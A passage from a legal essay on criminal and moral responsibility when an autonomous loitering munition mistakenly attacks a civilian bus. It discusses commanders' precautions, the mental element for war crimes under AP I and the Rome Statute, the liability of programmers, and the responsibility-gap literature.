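Under this rule, the brigade commander is not judged on what investigators discover later about the munition, but he can be judged on what he could have found out himself. Article 86(2) depends on the information he *had*, whereas information can be reasonably available to a commander who never asked for it. If he could have got a report on how the munition performs in rain by phoning the test centre, he may have breached Article 57 by not calling, even though he could not be liable as a superior because he lacked notice.

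### Before the launch

The brigade commander has the most options before his crews launch the munitions, starting with training. Spadaro says operators should learn how the system works, how it can malfunction and how to deactivate it. The commander needs to understand it well enough to judge whether his crews can use it lawfully in the circumstances. Buchan and Tsagourias add that he should have good reason to be confident that it will comply with the law and that he can intervene if it does not.

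The commander also has to make sure that somebody has tested the weapon. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that nobody can check every line of code for defects, and a brigade has no laboratory. But its staff can compare the conditions in the trial report with those where they plan to use the weapon. If engineers tested the munition on dry, open ground and the brigade is about to use it over wet roads lined with trees, the staff can spot the problem without knowing anything about software. They should also check whether the report describes the version they have. Buchan and Tsagourias warn commanders to limit automatic updates, because an update could make a weapon less able to comply with the law.

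Limits on the weapon's use are especially valuable because they do not require anyone to know what might go wrong. Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, compares the anti-personnel landmine with Phalanx, a gun system that automatically shoots down missiles approaching American warships. Neither can judge as a human would whether its target is lawful. Most states have banned the mine, while Phalanx is uncontroversial, and Corn attributes the difference to their surroundings. Anyone may step on a mine, but very little except a missile flies fast and low towards a warship. His argument holds only while the surroundings stay as simple as planners assumed. They did not over Kuwait in 2003, when a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet.

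In *Command Responsibility*, Miller, a US Army lawyer, works through an example much like the bus case. His imaginary weapon hunts tanks and mistakes civilian objects for targets slightly more often than a human would. Its commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns, use it when there is little civilian traffic and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. Closer to town, she might add no-fire zones around hospitals and places of worship, or require a human to supervise it. Miller thinks any such weapon must at least allow limits on where and when it operates.

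The invented figures from the trial report show how much these limits can achieve. With 10 armoured vehicles and 300 civilian lorries in the area, almost half of the classifier's targets were civilian. If roadblocks and an early start reduce the lorries to 30, the same classifier will mislabel about one of them, and only about one in twelve of its targets will be civilian.

Limiting the number of engagements also helps. If each engagement has an independent 1% chance of error, cutting the number from 40 to 10 reduces the chance of at least one error from 33% to just under 10%. If all the munitions share a fault, the chance that it appears stays the same, but it can cause at most 10 wrong attacks instead of 40. The commander can do better still by launching one munition and checking what it hit before launching the others, which might prevent further wrong attacks, though not the first.

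He can also shorten the flight, so that his information about the road is more recent, or narrow the target profile to tracked vehicles. Each limit reduces what the attack can achieve. A narrower profile will miss wheeled enemy troop carriers, and a commander who holds munitions back will destroy fewer tanks. Whether a limit is feasible depends partly on how much it reduces the attack's effect, and he has to judge this before he knows whether anything will go wrong.

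### While the munitions are in the air

Once the munitions are flying, the main measures are to watch them and stop them. Miller describes this in Patriot's automatic mode, in which the system engages targets unless the operator intervenes. To intervene effectively, the operator needs a picture he can understand, a working control and enough time. An operator watching six munitions at once may have all three for one munition and none for the other five. Spadaro notes that swarms make this harder, because people can influence how the individual drones respond to each other but cannot control the swarm as a whole.

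An operator who sees that a munition is heading for a bus and can still divert it must do so, because the nature of the target has become apparent. Without a radio link, the target's nature may not become apparent to anyone. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, observes that attackers have never been able to recall some weapons, such as a shell fired from a field gun. In his view, the duty to cancel applies until launch. He also writes that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack based on evidence from outside or from its own sensors.

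These two statements are hard to reconcile unless launching a loitering munition only begins a search and each dive at a vehicle is a separate attack, which seems the better view. A shell lands within a minute or so, when little on the road will have changed, but a market can open during the two hours a loitering munition may stay in the air. If launching the munition were treated like firing a shell, an army could escape the duty to cancel an attack simply by building weapons that stay in the air longer and leaving out the radio.

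Enemy jamming can also cut a link that worked at launch. Miller suggests that commanders should decide in advance what the weapon will do if this happens. It can carry on if the mission would be lawful without supervision, but otherwise it must stop attacking. The 2012 US directive that he quotes already barred semi-autonomous weapons from selecting new targets after losing contact. If a weapon cannot follow such an instruction, Miller would have the commander plan as though no one will supervise it.

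If a commander learns of a fault when the munitions can no longer receive signals, he cannot be liable for failing to send one, but he may have other ways to protect people. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that if a cyber weapon goes wrong inside a closed enemy network, it may be necessary and reasonable to tell the enemy. The brigade commander could similarly broadcast a warning to keep off the road, or send military police to close it if his side holds the area. A warning would also tell the enemy where not to drive tanks, but he may be willing to accept that for the rest of the afternoon.

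### Must a human judge each target?

Jensen argues that Article 57 does not require human judgment at the moment of attack, because it prescribes an analysis without specifying that a human must carry it out. He adds that a machine may one day do the analysis as well as a human, or better. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that there was "nothing intrinsically valuable" about operating a weapon manually. The ICRC disagrees. In a passage Jensen quotes, it says that the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks must make judgments specific to the context, and that the design and use of AI systems must enable them to do so.

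Jensen uses an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof to show how little some attackers already judge for themselves. An F-16 pilot bombs an enemy position in bad weather. He cannot see it, has not gathered the intelligence and makes no legal analysis of his own, so he relies on his superiors and the aircraft's computer. The example does show that the person releasing a weapon does not always check the target. But a targeting team, including a lawyer, had reviewed the position before the pilot took off, whereas nobody had reviewed the bus.

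The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Jensen also quotes, objects that terms such as proportionality are deliberately vague, to leave room for context and expert judgment, whereas a machine needs precise labels to learn from. Jensen replies that this is a technical obstacle, not a legal prohibition, and that states may not use a weapon that cannot meet the standard. The treaty text supports him insofar as it never mentions human judgment, but it places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who under current law are people. If the brigade commander leaves the final check to a munition, he therefore needs good reason to believe that it can do the check on that road and in that weather.

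### After the bus

The commander should first ground the remaining munitions of the same type, or at least keep them away from civilian traffic. He should also preserve the flight data and report the strike. If the programmers cannot fix a design flaw at once, Buchan and Tsagourias would have him keep the weapon out of the field until the flaw is fixed. The corrected version needs its own tests, because results for the old software may not apply to the new.

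Miller expects a higher headquarters with technical experts to investigate, since few brigades could explain a classifier's decision. When the experts cannot explain it either, he writes, commanders will probably have to restrict the weapon's use severely or conclude that they can no longer use it lawfully. The choice may depend on how much the investigators can establish without a full explanation. If every error happened in heavy rain, a commander could reasonably fly the munitions on dry days without knowing how the rain affected the sensor. If the errors have no visible pattern, the commander has no basis for a restriction.

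Miller adds that a commander who fails to investigate and keeps using a weapon where it may malfunction could be criminally liable. But if the operator did nothing wrong, the commander has no crime to punish. The commander's reasons to ground the munitions concern the next launch, because he is now on notice that they may malfunction and still owes civilians constant care.

The brigade may also get a new commander before the investigation ends. International courts have held that a superior is not liable for crimes that subordinates committed before he took over. Buchan and Tsagourias think this is a mistake, and would require a new commander who learns of a weapon's past crimes to have it reassessed, reprogrammed or decommissioned. Even under the existing rule, he cannot ignore his predecessor's reports, because if he finds one about the bus and sends the same munitions down the same road,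 he has made that decision himself.

### Leaving the weapon on the ground

A commander who cannot predict what a munition will hit can still usually prevent it from hitting a bus by not launching it. The law recognises this as a possible measure. Article 57 requires attackers to refrain from some attacks, and the *Bemba* trial judges included postponing operations among the steps a commander may have to take.

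The military reply is that holding a weapon back can also be dangerous. Miller's commander could attack the tanks with helicopters, which might put civilians at less risk, but she needs the helicopters in the towns, where their pilots can distinguish enemy fighters from civilians. Sending them to the road might move the danger from one group of civilians to another. If the autonomous weapon made far fewer mistakes than a human, using it could even be one of the precautions the law requires. Corn adds that armies may lawfully send soldiers into battle even though no amount of training eliminates human error. He would allow autonomous weapons once tests show that commanders can be at least as confident in them as in soldiers.

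This reply is strong when the commander has evidence of how the weapon performs in similar conditions. It is much weaker without that evidence, because he cannot claim that an untested munition is safer than a helicopter. He also cannot properly judge whether to expect excessive civilian harm if he has no idea how often the munition will select the wrong vehicle. Military need also matters. If the enemy column is still a day's drive away, he can wait for the rain to stop.

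The *Bemba* appeal suggests that a commander does not have to withdraw a weapon from use if he can reasonably expect a less disruptive measure to work. A roadblock may be enough if the weapon is known to perform poorly in heavy traffic. He would have little reason to withhold the weapon if thorough testing had revealed no serious problem.

If division headquarters has ordered the commander to attack with these munitions, he may lack the power to cancel the mission. He can still tell headquarters that nobody has tested them in rain, ask for a postponement and keep a record of the answer.

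## Can whoever launches the weapon be guilty of a war crime directly?

A commander who sends out munitions he has doubts about is responsible for that decision, and a court can try him for it without having to find a subordinate guilty. It can also try the operator who launched them, even if he has no subordinates and so falls outside Article 86(2). In either case, the prosecution must prove that the attack on the bus was a war crime and that the accused had the state of mind the crime requires.

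The brigade commander could be a perpetrator even if he never touched the munition. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person can commit a crime alone, jointly with others or through another person, and can also be liable for ordering one. Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the ICC convicted in 2012 of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight, argued on appeal that only someone who takes part directly can be a joint perpetrator. The appeals chamber disagreed in *The Prosecutor v. Thomas Lubanga Dyilo* (2014), reasoning that a person in the background can be as blameworthy as the one who carries out the act, or more so. The case against the brigade commander would therefore depend mainly on what he knew and wanted.

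### "Wilfully" in Additional Protocol I

Grave breaches under Article 85(3) of Additional Protocol I (AP I) include making civilians the object of attack and launching an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive loss of civilian life, injury or damage. The attacker must act "wilfully", and the attack must cause death or serious injury.

The ICRC's 1987 commentary says that a person acts wilfully if his mind is on the act and its consequences and he wills them. The commentary includes recklessness, describing it as the attitude of someone who, "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening". It excludes ordinary negligence, so an officer who never considered that the weapon might hit a bus has not acted wilfully.

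The Yugoslav tribunal (ICTY) adopted this explanation in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo for almost two years from September 1992. Prosecutors accused him of a long campaign of sniping at and shelling the city's civilians. The trial chamber held in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003) that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. The appeals chamber also accepted recklessness as sufficient, but excluded "mere negligence". It recalled this in Strugar's case, in a passage the Case Matrix Network reproduces.

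The trial chamber was less clear about what the attacker must know. It wrote that he must have been "aware or should have been aware" that the people he attacked were civilians, which sounds like the negligence it had just excluded. An ICTY summary of the case has only "was aware". Both the judgment and the summary add that, where there was doubt, prosecutors must show that no reasonable person could have believed the target was a combatant. One way to reconcile these passages is to treat the reasonable-person test as evidence of what the attacker knew. If no reasonable person in his position could have believed the target was a combatant, he probably did not believe it either.

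Galić's case also differs from the bus case because a sniper who fires at a figure in a doorway has chosen his target and is reckless about who it is, whereas the brigade commander chose enemy armour and risked the munition selecting something else. The tribunal never had to decide whether a commander in that position has made civilians the object of an attack. His lawyers could argue that he had not, even if he accepted that some might die. A prosecutor could reply that the munition locked on to the bus and dived at it, and that the commander had left it to select the target. The prosecutor seems to have the better argument, since otherwise a commander could reduce his liability by delegating more of the targeting to the weapon.

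The meaning of recklessness is also somewhat unclear. Bo and colleagues distinguish it from *dolus eventualis*, a related concept in civil-law countries such as Germany. A reckless person foresees a harmful result and deliberately takes an unjustifiable risk of causing it. *Dolus eventualis* generally requires him also to accept the result, reconcile himself to it or be indifferent to it. The ICRC uses the word "recklessness", but its definition is closer to *dolus eventualis* because it requires acceptance. Suppose the commander knows that the munitions may hit buses but sincerely trusts a flimsy roadblock to keep buses away. He may have taken an unjustifiable risk without accepting that the munitions would hit a bus.

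Recklessness is not enough for the grave breach of launching an indiscriminate attack, which requires knowledge of the excessive harm.

### Intent and knowledge in the Rome Statute

The equivalent crime in the Rome Statute is "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians. A prosecutor need not prove that the attack killed or injured anyone. A separate crime covers an attacker who knows that the civilian harm will be "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage he expects.

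Under Article 30, a person is guilty of a crime only if he acts with intent and knowledge, unless the Statute provides otherwise. He intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

ICC judges have disagreed about the words "will occur". *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes* (Greipl, 2023) begins its account with a 2007 pre-trial decision in Lubanga's case, which read the words to cover a suspect who saw a risk and accepted it. The pre-trial chamber in Bemba's case rejected this reading two years later. In March 2014, the judges who tried Germain Katanga, another Congolese militia leader, held that it must be nearly impossible for the accused to foresee that the consequence would not occur. That December, the appeals chamber in Lubanga's case held that "will occur" means "virtual certainty".

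This standard is much higher than the one for superiors. In *Strugar*, information alarming enough to justify further inquiry put a commander on notice of his subordinates' crimes. A commander with the same information may be far from virtually certain that his own attack will hit civilians. Zamani thinks the ICC's threshold is increasingly ill-suited to autonomous military operations.

On one reading of Article 30, even a deliberate killer could use a weapon's unpredictability as a defence. Greipl imagines a soldier who wants to kill a wounded enemy and does so with a learning weapon. Most scholars think that his wish to kill is enough, whatever the chance of success. Others argue that, because Article 30 requires both intent and knowledge, he must also have known that the weapon would kill the enemy. He could then argue that the weapon was too unpredictable for him to know this. Greipl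 calls this result undesired, and it is hard to see why states would have wanted it.

### Can awareness of a risk be enough?

*Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), by Marta Bo, the SIPRI report's lead author, examines the crime of attacking civilians. The paper covers semi-autonomous weapons and AI that helps people choose targets, but loitering munitions raise the same difficulty. A person launches an attack knowing that it may hit civilians, without wanting it to or being sure that it will. Bo argues that courts could better capture this person's wrongdoing if they interpreted the crime to include recklessness and *dolus eventualis*.

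The Rome Statute leaves some room for this. Article 30 applies "unless otherwise provided", and the crime's definition includes its own mental element, "intentionally". Bo and colleagues note that scholars disagree about whether it means the same as "intent and knowledge" in Article 30. If it does not, ICC judges might interpret it as broadly as the Yugoslav tribunal interpreted "wilfully".

But the states that negotiated the Rome Statute did not use "wilfully" for this crime, and in ordinary speech "intentionally" does not normally describe taking a risk. Article 22 of the Statute also requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and to resolve ambiguities in favour of the accused. Greipl sees advantages in a lower standard but points out that it would have to apply to everyone accused of the crime, not only to people who use AI. Bo makes a good case for what the law should be, but the ICC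 would probably not accept her interpretation today.

Bo also finds that the lower standard would rarely be enough for a conviction. Even *dolus eventualis* requires someone to have seen the risk, and in most of the situations she considers, working with an automated system changes what people perceive. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* (2021) summarises both parts of her argument. For example, an operator may see no risk to accept if his screen labels every target "armoured vehicle" in the same green letters, whether the software's confidence is very high or very low. Bo's interpretation would cover a commander who knew about a danger and ignored it, but not one who couldn't see it because of how his equipment displayed the information.

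How much a user needs to know is also unsettled. According to Bo and colleagues, some writers want users to have technical knowledge of how the weapon reaches its results, while others ask only that users understand its likely effects in the particular attack. They accept that users can rely on the people who developed and tested it. Article 36 of AP I requires states to review the legality of new weapons, and reviewers' recommendations can end up in the weapon's manual. If the manual includes an instruction not to use the munition in towns, a commander who does so gives prosecutors evidence of what he knew or intended.

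### Three versions of the bus

The table below applies these standards to the commander in three versions of the case. It assumes that the munition made the bus the object of an attack and that passengers died. The last column shows the result if the ICC accepted Bo's interpretation.

| What the commander knew | AP I, attacking civilians | Rome Statute, as the ICC reads Article 30 | Rome Statute, if recklessness were enough |
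|---|---|---|---|
| He had no warning of any kind | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| He knew that the munition sometimes mistook buses for troop carriers in towns, and sent it over a town | Probably guilty, if he accepted an unjustifiable risk | Not guilty, unless a strike on civilians was virtually certain | Probably guilty |
| He knew that about half of its targets would be civilian, and did not care | Guilty | Uncertain | Guilty |

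The commander with no warning would be acquitted under every standard, because nobody can intend, know of or accept a danger he has not foreseen. He might have been careless, for instance by not reading the manual, but neither treaty makes it a war crime to attack civilians negligently. Some states do punish this under their own laws.

In the second version, the commander's guilt depends on the details of his decision. If he had read about the failures and sent the munition over the town centre at midday because he was in a hurry, a court applying AP I could well find him reckless. If he had limited the flight to an industrial estate on a Sunday, after a drone had found it empty, the risk might have been justifiable. The operator would be guilty only if he too knew about the failures. Knowing that a munition "sometimes" hits buses would not meet the ICC's standard of virtual certainty.

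The third commander is indifferent, which is one of the attitudes that count as *dolus eventualis*. A court might conclude that he wanted to hit civilians, since the trial chamber in Galić's case held that certain apparently disproportionate attacks may justify inferring that civilians were the real object of the attack. But if the ICC's judges believed that he did not care what the munitions hit, they could not treat this attitude alone as intent, and the prosecution would have to rely on the numbers.

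### When some error is almost certain

Suppose the third commander launches six munitions, and each attacks one vehicle. If half of the targets are civilian and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one munition attacks a civilian vehicle is over 98%. He may be virtually certain that this will happen, even though the chance for any one munition is only 50%.

The Lubanga appeal gives the prosecution some support. Lubanga and others had planned to build an effective army and control Ituri, a region of eastern Congo. The ICC judges accepted that the plan may have included lawful goals, but they relied on the virtual certainty that carrying it out would lead to the recruitment and use of children under 15. They looked at the plan as a whole rather than at each child. Greipl notes that a person who uses a weapon against a group, without caring which of its members it harms, has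 the necessary will towards all of them. The commander therefore has no defence merely because he did not know which bus the munition would hit.

But Lubanga's forces were recruiting people, and the leaders knew that some of the recruits were children, whereas the brigade commander's munitions were searching for tanks. The ICC's Elements of Crimes, which states adopted to help the court's judges, also require that the perpetrator intended civilians to be the object of the attack. It is not obvious that a commander who is almost sure one of six munitions will pick the wrong object intends that result.

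The prosecution's argument would also convict a general who sends thousands of well-trained gunners into a long war. He can be virtually certain that one of them will mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one. If certainty that some mistake will happen amounted to intent, he would be guilty however low the gunners' error rate was. The obvious difference in the prosecution's case is that an error rate of one in two is unjustifiable, but asking whether a risk was justifiable is a test of recklessness, which the ICC has kept out of Article 30.

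Near-certainty about the total therefore does not prove intent for any one attack. It could prove intent for the whole operation if a court treats the operation as a single attack, but the Lubanga judgment does not settle whether courts should.

The crime of launching a disproportionate attack may fit better, because it requires comparing the total civilian harm with the overall military advantage. A commander who expects to destroy three tanks and three civilian vehicles has a fair idea of the harm to civilians. The prosecution would still have to prove he knew that harm would be clearly excessive. It would also have to persuade the judges to count vehicles attacked by mistake as incidental losses, which defence lawyers would dispute. An operator who launched only one of the six munitions would be harder to convict, because he faced only an even chance of hitting a civilian vehicle.

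### Mistakes of fact

Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility "only if it negates the mental element required by the crime". The article does not require the mistake to be reasonable. A commander who honestly but foolishly believed a town was empty may therefore lack intent, although the more foolish the mistake, the less likely judges are to believe him. Such a mistake is less likely to excuse him under the test in Galić's case, which depends on what a reasonable person could have believed.

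In the original bus case, the munition's software, not a person, classified the bus as a troop carrier. The humans were mistaken about the munition, which they expected to attack only armour. If they had no warning, this belief rules out both intent and recklessness. The commander who knew that half of the targets would be civilian cannot plead this mistake, because he did not expect the munition to attack only armour.

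A prosecutor might borrow a rule from national law for attackers who aim at one person and hit another. English and Italian law transfer the attacker's intent to the actual victim. German law generally treats the case as an attempt against the intended victim and a negligent killing of the other. Greipl discusses these rules using the example of a soldier who sends a learning weapon to kill one wounded enemy, but the weapon kills another instead. These rules do not help with the bus, because intending to destroy an enemy tank is lawful, so there is no guilty intent to transfer.

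The operator may also realise his mistake while the attack is still under way. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes a case from Bo's work in which a weapon that should attack a tank targets a bus full of civilians instead. Suppose the operator sees the bus on a video feed and has a working abort button, but does not press it. He now knows what the weapon is attacking, but his only act was a launch he believed was lawful, so the prosecution would have to base its case on his failure to stop the attack.

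Article 86(1) of AP I covers grave breaches that result from a failure to act, but the Rome Statute has no such general rule, because its negotiators could not agree on one. According to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), another obstacle is that only crimes defined by a result seem possible to commit by omission. Attacking civilians is such a crime under AP I, which requires death or serious injury, but not under the Rome Statute. An operator who watches and does nothing is therefore easier to prosecute under a national law that follows AP I than at the ICC.

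### Weapons that nobody can aim or limit

A prosecutor could argue that the commander should never have launched such a weapon, instead of arguing about the bus. Article 51(4) of AP I prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the treaty requires. If nobody can predict what kind of vehicle a munition will attack, launching it over a busy road may be indiscriminate even if it happens to hit only tanks.

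An unlawful attack is not automatically a war crime. Bo and colleagues explain that neither treaty defines a separate crime of indiscriminate attack for violations of the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets. International courts have dealt with such attacks under the crime of attacking civilians. The trial chamber in Galić's case agreed that attacks which strike civilians and military objectives without distinction "may qualify as direct attacks against civilians". A commander who did not wish to hit civilians could therefore be guilty, but only if he acted wilfully. If he and the testers believed the munition could recognise armour, he did not knowingly use an indiscriminate weapon.

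It is also unclear how unpredictable a weapon must be to count as indiscriminate. A munition that reliably attacks only tanks is not indiscriminate just because its user doesn't know which tank it will attack. Bo and colleagues ask whether a weapon programmed to attack several separate targets without human approval is directed at a specific military objective, and how precise and reliable it would have to be. Bo (2025) points out in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that states have not agreed on how much error is tolerable. Corn's comparison of landmines with the Phalanx gun suggests that the answer depends largely on where the commander uses the weapon.

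Under AP I, at least, this is probably the best charge against the commander who knew that half of the targets would be civilian. A weapon with that record barely distinguishes civilians from military targets on that road. Since he knew this, the prosecution does not have to prove that he foresaw the attack on this particular bus.

### Programmers

The person who knows that a weapon cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones may be a programmer. Bo (2022), in *Are programmers in or ‘out of’ control?*, considers whether programmers can be perpetrators of war crimes in their own right. She thinks this is more likely when they have built such a weapon than when soldiers misuse one that can tell the difference.

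The law of war crimes applies only during an armed conflict, and the crime must be connected with that conflict. The programmer may have written the munition's software years before the war began. Bo replies that some programmers write or update software during the fighting, and that the effects of earlier decisions appear when the weapon behaves as they programmed it. The first reply easily covers someone who sends out a faulty update in the second week of a war. The second is harder to accept because, although the attack takes place during the conflict, a programmer working in peacetime may have had no idea that there would be a war, so it may be difficult to connect his state of mind with the conflict.

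The prosecution must also prove causation. Under the Rome Statute, it would have to link the programmer's work to the munition's attack on the bus, and under AP I to the passengers' deaths. The usual starting point is the "but for" test, under which conduct is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Too many people count as causes under this test, because the attack depended on the commander and the operator as well as the programmer. Bo therefore favours theories of causation that also consider which risks the programmer could foresee and which he had a duty to prevent as part of his job.

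On this approach, a programmer could be held responsible for a badly designed recognition algorithm, but perhaps not for images that an outside company had mislabelled if he could not have anticipated the errors. His responsibility for the effects of enemy interference would depend on the attack, because some attacks on software are predictable enough for him to guard against. If nobody could have foreseen the fault, the prosecution would fail on causation as well as on the mental element.

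Carelessness would not make the person who launches the weapon guilty of a war crime either. According to Bo, the law of war has no crime of negligently attacking civilians, whereas under the law on road deaths a programmer could in principle be guilty of negligent homicide. After a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors charged the person supervising the car with an offence of negligence, while the criminal investigation into Uber ended without charges.

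Charging the programmer as an accomplice may not be easier. Heller thought that a court could convict a programmer of aiding and abetting if he knew that a weapon mistook police uniforms for military ones. But Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers people who assist "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime, and a programmer who kept quiet about a fault to meet a delivery date had a different purpose. There may also be no crime to assist if the crew is innocent.

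The Statute covers a person who commits a crime through an innocent person, but the ICC judges in Lubanga's case based this form of liability on control over that other person. A programmer who hides a fault has no authority over the crew, although his claim to have had no control would be weaker if he had deceived them into attacking a target he had chosen. Suppose he secretly changes the target profile to match buses during a war, knowing that a crew will launch the munition the next morning. A prosecutor could show intent, a causal link and a connection with the conflict. If the programmer had instead skipped a rain test before the war to save a week, the prosecutor would struggle to prove any of the three.

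## Is there a responsibility gap, and is it new?

If a court acquits the commander, the operator and the programmer, the bus passengers' families may conclude that nobody is responsible. That could mean that nobody is morally to blame, that nobody is criminally liable or that nobody has to pay compensation. One of these claims can be true while the others are false. A commander who took a foolish risk may deserve blame even if no court could convict him, and a state may owe the families money even if none of its soldiers did anything wrong.

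Writers on the responsibility gap often mean different things by it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability* (McDougall, 2019) covers only criminal responsibility under international law. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023) surveys the debate about moral responsibility for lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Oimann finds that those who believe in a gap usually make only the narrow claim that, after a weapon has done harm, it would be unfair to hold any individual user morally responsible for the outcome.

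Money cannot fill that gap. Oimann draws on the philosopher John Danaher, who thinks people instinctively look for someone to punish when something terrible happens. When no suitable person exists, he calls this a "retribution gap". The bus passengers' families could receive a generous payment and still feel that nobody had answered for the deaths.

Oimann also separates easy cases from hard ones. If an engineer deliberately programs a weapon to kill civilians, he is responsible, and the weapon is just his tool. In a hard case, the weapon does harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly. She then sorts the literature by whether hard cases leave a responsibility gap, whether that gap is a new moral problem, and whether anyone can close it.

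### Learning machines and killer robots

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, writing about learning machines in general. As Oimann presents it, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict or control it.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody can. If it departs from its specifications, the developers are at fault. If it meets them but someone uses it wrongly, the user is at fault.
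3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, using data from its surroundings, so neither developers nor users can predict or control everything it does.
4. The machine is not a moral agent, so it cannot be responsible either.
5. When such a machine does harm that nobody could predict or control, nobody is responsible.

The munitions in the bus case don't quite fit this argument. Their manufacturer trained the classifier before delivery, and unless someone changes the software, the classifier should label the same image the same way every time. The trouble was that nobody had tested it on an image like the one the bus produced. Matthias's third step is more convincing for a weapon that keeps learning in the field.

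His first step is also open to challenge. Someone who sends out a machine knowing that he cannot predict its behaviour has still foreseen that it may do something he does not expect, and he controls whether to use it at all. Most people who deny that there is a gap start from a version of this objection.

Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied the idea to weapons in 2007. He argued that programmers are not responsible for choices they could not have predicted, and that it would be unfair to blame the commander if the weapon can set its own targets, because his order no longer determines whom it attacks. He also argued that the weapon itself cannot be held responsible, since nobody can punish a machine in a way that would matter to it. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control them fully but are not mature enough to bear full responsibility.

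He then added the moral premise that fighting a just war requires someone to accept responsibility for each death, including the deaths of enemy soldiers. If nobody can fairly accept responsibility for the deaths that autonomous weapons cause, it is wrong to use these weapons. His conclusion therefore doesn't depend on how often they make mistakes.

Sparrow's argument is weakest on the commander. Gunners have always fired shells without knowing exactly where they would land, and nobody thinks this frees their commander from responsibility for the risk. Sparrow answers that a shell does not choose its target. Oimann thinks much of the disagreement depends on what writers compare an autonomous weapon to. Those who liken it to a tool tend to deny that there is a gap, while those who liken it to a soldier tend to see one. But whichever comparison is better, the brigade commander chose the area,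 the time and the target profile, so he remains responsible for those choices even if he is not responsible for the munition's choice of the bus.

### Human Rights Watch on commanders

*Mind the Gap*, which Human Rights Watch published in 2015 with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, made the best-known legal argument for a responsibility gap. It concerned fully autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without meaningful human control. It accepted that a court could convict someone who used such a weapon in order to kill civilians. It argued that in other cases prosecutors would have to turn to command responsibility, which would fail for several reasons.

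Human Rights Watch argued that a robot has no guilty mind, so it cannot commit a crime that its commander should have prevented. Even if its acts counted as crimes, the commander would often not know about them in advance, might be too slow to stop them, and could not punish the robot afterwards. Human Rights Watch also doubted that victims could win damages, partly because American law gives the armed forces and their contractors broad immunity from lawsuits. It concluded that states should ban such weapons.

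The argument about the guilty mind is the strongest, given the ruling in Naser Orić's case. The arguments about knowledge and punishment are weaker, because the tribunals accept notice of a risk as sufficient knowledge and have not always required a commander to be able to both prevent and punish crimes.

Even if all three arguments succeed, they show only that a commander is not liable as the superior of the *weapon*. He could still be liable as the superior of a guilty human, or as a perpetrator. The criminal gap is therefore real but limited mainly to cases where everyone was careful, or where someone was careless or reckless but the court requires intent.

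### Is somebody always to blame?

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, denies that there is a moral responsibility gap, even if there is a legal one. He argues that politicians and commanders who deploy a weapon are morally responsible for the harm it does if they knew or should have known that its effects were unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

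Miller understands this shared responsibility as joint responsibility. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. A drone crew correctly concludes from close-up images that he is, and the operator kills him on the commander's order. Each of them is responsible for his own contribution and, together with the others, for the man's death. This account does not require blaming the group as an entity separate from its members.

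Everyone in this example was working towards the same result, but nobody in the bus case wanted to destroy a bus, so Miller has to rely on what the people involved knew or should have known. If it is enough to know that a weapon is unpredictable in some general way, he would hold a commander responsible whether the commander tested his munitions in every kind of weather or skipped the tests, which seems harsh. In a later journal article, Miller (2025) softens the claim, writing that "arguably" there is no moral gap, and notes that being responsible for something is not the same as being blameworthy for it.

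This distinction makes his position easier to accept, but it also concedes to Sparrow that there may be nobody to blame for what happened to the bus. The careful commander may be responsible in the sense that he has to explain his decision to the families and accept it as his own, without having done anything that deserves blame.

Lukas Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that any accountability gap is "a result of deliberate or negligent institutional choice" rather than of technology. He worries that commanders will use AI as a "moral car wash", letting confidence scores and automated checks make a killing feel technically authorised instead of personally chosen. In his view, a commander who has a machine carry out an attack remains responsible for it. His model is the US Navy, which relieves a captain of command after a negligent collision even if she was asleep in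 her cabin.

The naval example shows that an institution can hold someone accountable for events she did not foresee, but the penalty is loss of command, not a criminal conviction. Filler explains that the navy removes leaders who fail to build organisations that can act responsibly without constant supervision, which implies that the captain did something wrong. A brigade commander whose crews were well trained and whose munitions had passed thorough tests has not failed in that way. Filler's argument is strongest when an army has rushed a weapon into service or left nobody in charge of checking it.

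A good record of what a system did does not by itself make anyone accountable. Some writers hope to close the responsibility gap with software that can explain its decisions, and the lawyer Dan Saxon thinks recordings from autonomous drones could eventually make individuals easier to convict. Oimann objects that a complete record would show who caused the harm but not who deserves blame for it. Investigators could trace an attack on a bus to one line of code and still find that the engineer who wrote it had done nothing wrong.

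Other lawyers deny that a hard case can arise if everyone obeys the law. McDougall quotes Charles Dunlap, who argues that anyone who deploys a weapon expecting it to attack unforeseeably commits a punishable breach by deploying it. Timothy McFarland similarly argues that launching a weapon is illegal if nobody can take the precautions needed to ensure that it attacks only lawful targets, and that anyone who does take them exercises enough control to be accountable.

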